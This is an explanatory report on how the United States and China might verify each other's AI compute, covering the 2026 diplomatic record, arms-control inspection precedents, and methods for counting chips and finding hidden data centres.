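# Mutual inspection of AI infrastructure by rival powers, and the funding of verification research

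## What is mutual inspection of AI, and how far have the United States and China got?

Mutual inspection of artificial intelligence is an arrangement in which two states give each other access to their AI facilities, records or devices, so that each can check whether the other is keeping an agreed rule. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no such arrangement. Researchers study the idea because each government might accept a limit on AI development if it were sure that the other kept it too, but neither will take the other's word. A state that kept the limit while its rival did not would fall behind in a technology that both treat as a source of military and economic strength.

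People in both capitals have described this bind in similar terms. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because the United States might pause and China might not. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring data centres, quotes the remark. Li Yan, who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, wrote after the September 2026 summit of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each has reason not to. Li says that calls to slow down are growing louder while everyone speeds up, and that nobody will pause alone (Li (李), in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*).

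Verification is how one party gets evidence that another is keeping a rule, and mutual inspection is one way to get it. Inspection does not itself penalize cheating, and in a strict prisoner's dilemma, evidence alone would not stop either side from cheating. The case for inspection therefore assumes that either both sides prefer joint restraint to cheating or a side caught cheating will face consequences.

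### What there is to count

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. A developer trains the model by running thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for weeks or months, adjusting the weights until the model performs well. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference, and it can happen on the same chips. The weights fit on a few storage drives, and anyone who copies them has the model.

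Training a model also takes skilled people, data and algorithms, but a foreign government would struggle to count these. Someone can carry an algorithmic idea across a border in their head. Computing power, or compute, is easier to track. Only a few firms can make the most advanced chips, a large training run needs thousands of them working together, and the building that holds them uses as much electricity as a town. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for thirty days (about 2.6 million seconds), can perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations, or roughly 10^25 at a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed. An inspector who has counted the chips can therefore work out, without seeing any code, the largest training run the site could have completed in a month.

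Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, based a draft treaty on this fact. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of operations (FLOP) in a training run and check the cap by tracking chips. But a chip count shows only a data centre's capacity. The same data centre can serve customers in the afternoon and train a successor model at night, so inspectors would need evidence of how the chips are used to enforce a limit on just one of those activities.

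### How verification differs from transparency, testing and regulation

Several other practices produce information about AI but are not verification. One is transparency, in which a developer publishes information. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants companies to share how far AI is automating their own research, and wants Congress to legislate on the subject. American readers would learn a good deal from these disclosures, but a Chinese official would still have only what American companies chose to say or were required by American law to say.

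Evaluation means testing what a model can do, such as whether it can write attack code. Even after a good evaluation, a rival may wonder whether the company deploys the model it tested, and whether there is an untested one in another building.

Domestic regulation comes closer, because a government can demand records from its own companies and punish them for falsifying those records. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the European Union, the United States and China already require some self-reporting from developers, but says this does not replace outside oversight. Brundage (2026), writing on audits of AI companies, finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. A rival state is in a weaker position than a domestic regulator, because it has no subpoena power and has to worry that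 the regulator and the company are on the same side.

Much of the technical literature does not address this last difficulty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, lists as a limitation that it does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### From a promise to a checkable claim

Suppose that both governments promised to "slow automated AI research", meaning the use of AI systems to write the code, design the experiments and run the tests that produce better AI systems. Neither could prove that the other had broken the promise, because it does not specify which research counts or how much it must slow. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines restrictions of this sort, on the premise that detailed proposals make discussion of agreements more concrete. It also acknowledges that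 research on verification can serve as a guide to evasion.

The remedy is to replace the promise with narrower statements that evidence could show to be false. For example:

- These are all the large clusters of AI chips that the company operates.
- Between these dates, these chips ran only inference.
- No training run at this site used more than a stated number of operations.
- The model now in service is the one that was tested.

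If every large cluster runs only inference, nobody trains a large new model, and automated researchers can't test their ideas at scale. They can still come up with ideas, because an AI agent that reads papers and writes code itself runs on inference. Inspectors could also mistake some training for inference. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model first generates many answers, which looks exactly like inference, and the developer then adjusts the weights according to how good the answers were. The claim therefore has to be something like "the weights at the end of the period are identical to the weights at the start", which an inspector can test.

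The claim about the tested model can be checked in a similar way. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and changing any number in the file changes the fingerprint. If the fingerprint taken on the day of the test matches that of the model in service, the model in service is the one that was tested. The match doesn't show whether the test was any good. All the claims about a particular site also depend on the list of sites being complete, because even an accurate log from a declared data centre contains no information about an undeclared one.

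Narrow claims also have the advantage that a yes-or-no answer reveals little else. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) makes this case to an American audience, though Amodo develops such tools and so has an interest in the conclusion. Dong, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a very similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong wants tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, and argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about weights or data. It is encouraging that a Chinese security scholar and a Western vendor agree on this, although neither has to negotiate which claims would be checked.

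### Three approaches to checking

The fullest joint treatment so far is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by twelve Chinese and Western specialists. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings such specialists together, published it on 24 November 2026. The paper examines how governance goals can become checkable claims. It divides the ways of checking them into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which it treats as complementary.

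On a natural reading, the labels refer to what the checker relies on. The earlier claim that a set of chips ran only inference could be checked in each of the three ways. Under oversight, inspectors visit the hall, auditors read the records, and employees can report a false claim, so the checker relies on access and on somebody's honesty. Under a proof-based approach, the operator hands over evidence that the other side can test for itself, by mathematics or by rerunning part of the work, and the checker relies on that evidence covering everything the chips did. Infrastructure-based verification builds the checking into the equipment, perhaps as a security feature in the chip or a monitor on the cables, and the checker relies on nobody having tampered with the device. The United Nations brief includes an example that fits each label: protection for whistleblowers, audit trails that are hard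 to falsify, and hardware that attests to what a developer has done with it.

Inspectors, logs and sealed devices are worth combining because they fail in different ways. An operator might bribe an inspector, leave an hour out of the logs, or open a sealed device, but doing all three and keeping the results consistent is much harder.

Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, is more hopeful. Even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, and that with serious effort they could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years. Both judgements are about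 what governments could do if they wanted to. *How to Catch a GPU* raises the possibility that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections will block verification before technical limits do, and the diplomacy of 2026 gives some reason to agree.

### The diplomatic record of 2026

President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement. The Chinese announcement did not specify the dialogue's scope. The newsletter AI Safety in China cites two hints. US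 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety.

On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Amodo, they asked the US government to support work on tools that would let humanity deliberately pace automated AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for the rapid progress towards fully automated AI research that worried the signatories, but had reservations about the rest of the case. The letter was not binding, but it made verification, previously mostly a subject for researchers, a demand of people who build AI systems.

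In September, Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI threats. On 24 September, with Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, while Xi said that AI must always stay under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reports both statements. On the evening of 25 September, the White House announced the result in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, meeting again by November, and would have a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The White House did not define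 an incident, as Stan noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

During preparations for the next leaders' meeting, Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

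Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the public record of what they agreed on AI is largely made up of remarks. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told NBC the same day that both men favoured at least some minimal limits. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026). He announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November, after returning to Washington, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could find no further details about them.

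Bessent described the most specific outcome in a television interview, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Nobody could check the promise, because "major" and "involved" have no agreed meaning and the evidence would lie inside military command systems that neither side is likely to open. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

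The official wording from Washington and Beijing that the press reported between May and late November does not mention inspection or verification. The closest thing to inspection is Bessent's exchange of testing practices, in which each side would describe its methods but neither would see the other's models. As of late November, no public report had established that the dialogue had held its promised round.

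### What each side wants

Trump gave the clearest explanation of the American position after the September summit. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and he put the American lead at a year or more. Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, supports dialogue so long as it does not "drift toward global governance", in words quoted by Stan. Bessent has been the most willing of the senior officials to deal with Beijing on AI, but he too insists that American laboratories must stay ahead.

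Chinese officials speak more warmly of joint responsibility and have asked for communication and human control in every round of talks. No published account reports that they have offered any access. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest in talks to fear of losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026).

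American officials fear that access through inspections would help China catch up. Chinese officials have reason to fear a count of their country's AI chips. Any limit on compute would need a reliable count, but Washington could also use it to judge how well its export controls were working.

Most scholars in the two countries are more constructive than their governments, but their proposals are mostly modest. Li proposes a system of risk warnings and incident reports, with agreed red lines for high-risk behaviour, and says that China is not seeking a solution in a single step. Under this proposal, mutual access to data centres remains a distant prospect. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that he wanted working teams to carry out what the leaders had already agreed. Dong's call for proof goes further than either. In the United States, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests limited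 sharing of information about emerging threats and about ways to test for dangerous capabilities. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out that even an incident channel requires each government first to make its own companies report incidents. McGuire's and Triolo's comments both appear in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

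The more ambitious ideas are advancing more slowly, through unofficial meetings of experts that diplomats call "Track Two". There, people can discuss things that their governments will not yet put on an agenda. A paper on verification by Chinese and Western authors is a similar unofficial exchange. Track Two talks have contributed to official agreements before. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden reached an understanding that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that this was possible only after years of quiet Track Two dialogue on that one topic.

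## What have rival powers let each other inspect before?

The 2024 understanding on nuclear decisions did not provide for inspections, so nobody can check compliance. Many older weapons agreements did provide for them. American and Soviet officers measured missiles at each other's bases, scientists from both countries measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and international inspectors still visit reactors and chemical plants. Inspectors had to deal with hosts who had secrets to protect and who might not have declared every site. Anyone inspecting AI would face both problems.

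### Missiles

In the early years of nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union did not let each other inspect their weapons on site. Their 1972 agreements on nuclear missiles and missile defences relied on satellites and other national technical means, because Moscow feared that inspectors would spy, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The two countries agreed to inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations, and sent inspectors to check the list it received.

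The first round, the baseline inspections, took 60 days in the summer of 1988. American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet teams made 31 inspections at 21 American sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Allies had to cooperate as well. Britain received Soviet inspectors at the American facilities at Greenham Common and Molesworth (Hansard, 1990). American AI companies also run data centres abroad, and the host countries would likewise have to agree to inspections.

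The inspectors mostly counted missiles and measured their length. After the baseline inspections, each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Inspectors also watched the other side destroy its missiles.

Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors living at one of the other's factories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans went to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled some of the banned missiles, and the Soviets went to a former rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk plant still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so inspectors had to tell the two apart as missiles came through the gate.

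Gate monitoring suits AI chips in one respect, because very few plants make the most advanced ones and resident inspectors could count them before they were shipped to data centres around the world. But chips would be harder to track than missiles. An SS-20 was about 16 metres long, and the treaty eliminated fewer than 3,000 missiles in all, whereas an AI chip fits in a coat pocket and the industry ships millions a year. Deleting a model is also harder to verify than destroying a missile, because a developer could wipe the weights in front of an inspector and still have a copy on another drive.

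The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The United States announced in October 2018 that it would leave the treaty and gave formal notice in February 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Although detecting the violation did not save the treaty, Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring, mainly by national technical means, was good enough to catch it.

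New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and nuclear bombers. It allowed 18 inspections a year (Kyiv Independent, *Russia unilaterally halts US inspections of its nukes under New START treaty*). Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. The two governments agreed to halt inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in February 2021 they extended the treaty by five years. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States tried to restart inspections in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine.

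New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but without verification. President Trump called this a good idea but apparently never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) points out that the treaty's expiry left the United States and Russia with no binding limits on their arsenals and no negotiations under way.

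Inspections under New START stopped because of the pandemic and then the war in Ukraine, not because the counting had failed. The treaty survived for almost six years without them, partly because missile forces change slowly. A large AI training run takes only weeks or months, so an AI agreement that lost its inspectors for even one year would have little left to support it.

### A nuclear explosion on the rival's soil

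The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It went unratified for sixteen years, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, in which technicians bury a cable near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the rate at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements, which the American research programme Project Vela had spent years improving. These can be made from far away, but they depend on knowing the local rock.

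In 1987 American and Soviet weapons scientists met in Geneva, and the two governments decided to settle the argument by experiment. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes a plan for one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, with both sides taking measurements on site each time. The yields were to be between 100 and 150 kilotons, close to the treaty limit, where accuracy mattered most. If the measurements proved accurate, the two governments would use the methods to verify compliance with the 1974 treaty and a 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

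The Nevada test took place on 17 August 1988 and the Semipalatinsk test on 14 September. The White House declared the same day that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). That verdict was predictable, since Washington had been promoting CORRTEX all along. The treaty ratifications that followed are better evidence of success. The 1974 treaty was ratified on 11 December 1990, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits to the experiment. The 1976 treaty followed the same year, with a right to inspect explosions close to its limit.

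This may be the easiest of these precedents to copy. The United States and China could agree to run one known training job in each country, let both sides attach their instruments, and compare the readings with what the machines actually did. Neither would have to accept a limit first or open a working data centre. But in 1988 the two sides already had a limit and a single number to measure. No such number exists for AI, so somebody would have to choose which claim to test. A monitor that reads an honest training job correctly might also fail against an operator who had spent a year working out how to fool it, so a proper joint experiment would have to include attempts to cheat.

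### Nuclear safeguards and the Iraqi surprise

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they comply. Its basic method is material accounting. Each state reports what nuclear material it has and where, plant operators record everything that enters or leaves, and inspectors compare the records with the material. Inspectors usually return every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to detect a loss before anyone could make a bomb from it. The IAEA's estimate of the plutonium needed for one weapon, called a significant quantity, is 8 kilograms.

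Inspectors can't measure every container precisely, so they pick some at random. If a state has taken material from one container in twenty, a random sample of *n* containers will miss all of the affected ones with a probability of roughly 0.95 to the power *n*. If each measurement is reliable, 45 measurements give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one, and 59 give 95 per cent. The IAEA aims for between 90 and 95 per cent with the most sensitive material, according to Baker. The size of the store hardly affects these figures. If an operator had altered one in twenty of the chips in a hall of 100,000, 45 checks would also give a 90 per cent chance of finding one, provided that the inspectors chose the chips and nobody could swap them first.

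Accounting has an excellent record at the sites it covers. Baker finds no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, the IAEA's standard system. States that wanted a bomb pursued it at other sites. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to those inspectors were visiting, and came close to succeeding. The outside world learned how close only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that standard safeguards missed.

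The inspectors had missed nothing they were assigned to find, because the negotiators who drew up the safeguards around 1970 had designed them for known facilities. According to experts Baker cites, the negotiators did so because they expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, thought most states could not build a complete fuel cycle, and believed no government would let inspectors roam its territory.

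After 1991, states negotiated a supplement, the Additional Protocol. A state that signs it must declare many more places, such as factories that make centrifuges, and inspectors can visit these at 24 hours' notice. With some qualifications, they can also ask to go almost anywhere else in the country and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. In Iran, they found uranium particles at three undeclared sites, and the government struggled to explain them. But the IAEA still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look, and it has difficulty showing that a state has nothing undeclared. For 2021, it reported that it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared material or activity in 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force.

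An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would invite the same evasion. Its inspectors would have no equivalent of the cloth that picks up traces of uranium, because training a model doesn't leave behind distinctive particles as enrichment does.

Nuclear safeguards are a more encouraging precedent for inspecting privately owned facilities. Many nuclear power companies are private, and they worried that inspections would lose them business or leak their designs. States without nuclear weapons feared that they would face this burden while their competitors did not. To reassure them, the nuclear-weapon states volunteered to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants. The United States, as the leader in AI, could make a similar offer, but so far it has treated its lead as a reason not to allow inspections.

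### Chemical plants and Britain's rehearsals

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention spend much of their time in commercial factories, because many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into ordinary products. From the convention's start in April 1997 to the end of 2002, they made about 1,300 inspections at facilities in 51 countries, as the OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) reports. (The OPCW is the body that carries out the inspections, and its figure includes changes of shift at plants where inspectors permanently watch the destruction of weapons.)

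The Chemical Weapons Convention protects hosts' secrets through a compromise called managed access. A host may cover equipment, log off computers and put away papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. If this keeps inspectors from answering a question, the host must make every reasonable effort to answer it some other way. The convention also has an annex on confidential information.

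Routine inspections cover only the sites that a state has declared, but any member can demand a challenge inspection of any facility in another member's territory, declared or not. The host may use managed access there too. The OPCW's governing council has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority. If it doesn't, the inspectors have up to 84 hours at the site (Tucker 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Gade (2013), a former chief inspector, calls this mechanism the most significant aspect of the convention.

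Nobody had used it by August 2002, and no use since then is publicly known. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations without asking for an inspection. Tucker mentions the politics of making a request, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear that the accused would demand an inspection in return. An American president who suspected China of hiding a data centre would have to weigh the same concerns, including that naming the building would hint at how the United States knew about it.

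Governments worried about challenge inspections long before the convention existed. Over two years, Britain ran six practice inspections at its own government facilities, including sensitive ones. The defence minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament in November 1990 that the aim was to see whether Britain could show that it was complying while protecting its national security (Hansard, 1990). Britain presented its results at the negotiations in Geneva and believed it was the first country to do such work. West Germany held its own trial at an air force ammunition depot in August 1989. Its *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) found that expert assessment and random checks could dispel most suspicion without revealing sensitive information.

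John Walker of the Foreign Office later summed up the lessons from British trials for Tucker's workshop. The main one was that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, if the hosts prepared it carefully. He also reported that hosts who were too helpful made the inspectors suspicious, and that paperwork a site kept for domestic regulators was useful evidence. Tucker notes that practice inspections in various countries used teams of about ten, while a large site might need far more people. The British trials also used British teams to inspect British bases, so they did not test inspection by a hostile power.

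Either government could begin mock inspections now, without an agreement with the other. The United States, for example, could send a team playing Chinese inspectors into an American data centre, with the company's consent, to learn what inspectors could establish and what they would see by accident. In a chemical plant, the secret recipe is usually separate from any evidence of nerve gas, so the host can hide the recipe and still let inspectors check for the gas. This may be harder in a data centre, where the computation that inspectors want to know about may itself be the secret.

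### The biological protocol

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors. In 1995, states began to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspicious events. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft protocol and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies.

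Biology was harder to inspect than missiles or uranium, and in some ways it is closer to AI. The vessels that grow a vaccine can also grow a pathogen, and private companies own most of them. Tracking quantities of material is of little use because a few cells can be grown into a stockpile in days, and model weights are even easier to copy.

An agreement on large AI training runs would have one advantage over an agreement on biological weapons, because inspectors could examine the large facilities that such runs need, whereas a biological weapons programme can fit into an ordinary laboratory. Once a model exists and can run on modest hardware, verification looks much more like it does for biological weapons.

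### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, concludes that "qualified optimism" is justified. The argument covers only AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and assumes checks through mechanisms on the chips themselves. Baker argues that preparation could reduce each likely obstacle, such as secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent, to a level that some nuclear agreement has coped with. Most importantly, engineers would have to develop secure, private and affordable ways of checking hardware. Governments would also have to set up a modest inspection system early, which they could strengthen later, much as the IAEA began with research reactors.

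Breaking up the problem this way is useful, but it understates the difficulty, because different nuclear agreements overcame different obstacles and an AI agreement might face all of them at once. Baker reports that the strongest system of each type has had no known major failure, but very few states have seriously tried to cheat one. Nuclear negotiators had also seen what the weapons could do. In 2023 Baker thought some of the risks from AI were more speculative, though the developers' letter of July 2026 suggests that this gap has narrowed.

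*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a more basic objection. In nuclear verification, satellites and similar tools produce physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Nothing comparable can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

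The objection is right about any rule on what a model can do or tends to do. It is much weaker against a rule on chips or operations, which are physical and countable by inspectors. Nuclear inspectors likewise weigh plutonium rather than measure harm, because nobody can build a plutonium bomb without it.

Compute is a less reliable measure of danger than plutonium. Physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, though critics think the IAEA's figure is several times too high. But as developers find better algorithms, a given level of AI ability takes less computing to reach, so a limit that is safe one year could be dangerous a few years later. An AI agreement would therefore need a quick way to revise its limits, and the IAEA's experience shows how slow changes can be. Its members could approve new inspection technology by majority vote, but the wider powers of the Additional Protocol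 needed ratification country by country. That took years longer, and many states still have not agreed to the protocol.

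## How could either side find computing power the other has hidden?

An AI agreement could fail as nuclear safeguards did in Iraq, because of an undeclared site. If a government opens every declared data centre to inspectors but trains a forbidden model in a secret one, the inspections do harm by reassuring the side that is being cheated. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore treat finding hidden computing power as a separate task. Besides checking what declared data centres do, a verifier has to rule out secret data centres and large, scattered collections of chips.

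### What a hidden site could do

Take 100,000 chips of the same class as Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing power. Each performs about 10^15 operations a second. With its share of the servers, networking and cooling, each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site needs 140 megawatts. At 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the site performs

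100,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations.

By published estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. The hidden site could repeat GPT-4's training fifteen times in those 90 days, or match Grok 4's in about five months. If the agreement leaves everyone else free to train larger models, a secret site of this size changes little. If it caps training runs at 10^26 operations, the site could train a model with three times the permitted computation in the same 90 days.

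A hundred thousand chips are easy to overlook in a national total. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. Its estimates imply roughly 22 million H100-equivalents worldwide and 2 million in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of the computing power added since 2022 at 72 per cent, which would give the United States about 16 million.

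In a national stock of ten million chips, a counting error of 1 per cent is enough to miss a hidden site of 100,000 chips. At the end of 2025, an error of 0.6 per cent would have been enough for the American stock, compared with 5 per cent for the Chinese stock. Chinese inspectors would therefore need a much more precise count of American chips than American inspectors would need of Chinese ones. The required precision also rises every year, because the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

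### Counting from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises verifiers to track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Such data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, so there may be no single large building to look for. Chips are easier to track because they come from a narrow supply chain. Inspectors would first locate existing chips through owners' declarations and their own visits, and would record new chips as they left the factory. Cameras in the data halls, or devices on the chips, would then show that the chips had not been moved.

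Either side could count chips at more than one point in the supply chain. Most leading AI chips start as silicon wafers at TSMC in Taiwan, which also packages them with their memory. That memory, a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American company. Epoch AI estimates how much of each component the main chip designers used in every quarter of 2024 and 2025, and its *AI chip components documentation* describes using the results to cross-check estimates of chip sales. A mismatch would need an explanation, for example if the memory makers had shipped enough for eleven million chips but the designers had reported selling ten million.

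Outsiders can't count AI chips to within 1 per cent. Companies often keep exact sales figures to themselves, so Epoch AI's totals rest on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An agreement could give inspectors the companies' own ledgers, but a factory could still hide chips by misreporting how many work. Some chips on every wafer don't, and the factory knows the proportion better than anyone else. If it reported that 80 per cent of its chips worked when the true figure was 81, it would have 12,500 unrecorded working chips for every million it declared. To catch this, inspectors would have to monitor testing and scrap as well as the chips leaving the factory.

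China's own production makes the search harder, because most public records concern American designs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. An inventory of American exports would miss all of Huawei's chips. Estimates of Huawei's output are imprecise. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a 2026 forecast equivalent to between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's newer and much faster B300 chips. The difference, nearly 100,000 B300s, is more computing power than the hidden site in the example has.

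China's total output of AI computing power is small. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Tracking memory imports is therefore a good way to count Chinese chips from outside China. This will stop working once Chinese firms make enough memory themselves, and counting the chips would then require access to Chinese factories.

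### Chips that have already gone missing

Smugglers have shown that chips can disappear on this scale. Epoch collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 and found allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of selling servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that sent most of them on to China. Epoch estimates that those servers held about 141,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill the hypothetical site, though prosecutors explicitly claim only that $510 million worth reached China.

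A count can fail even when the seller takes part in it. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia counted every chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

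To estimate the total from known cases, Epoch had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered. It used a central value of about 25 per cent, influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It made a second estimate by multiplying the number of vendors on China's grey market by the volume each might sell. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The rough agreement between the methods is reassuring, but the range is still 1.3 million wide, enough for thirteen hidden sites of 100,000 each.

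Trade statistics offer a rougher check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch calls this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. A mismatch like this can show that the trade records are wrong, but not which building the servers went to.

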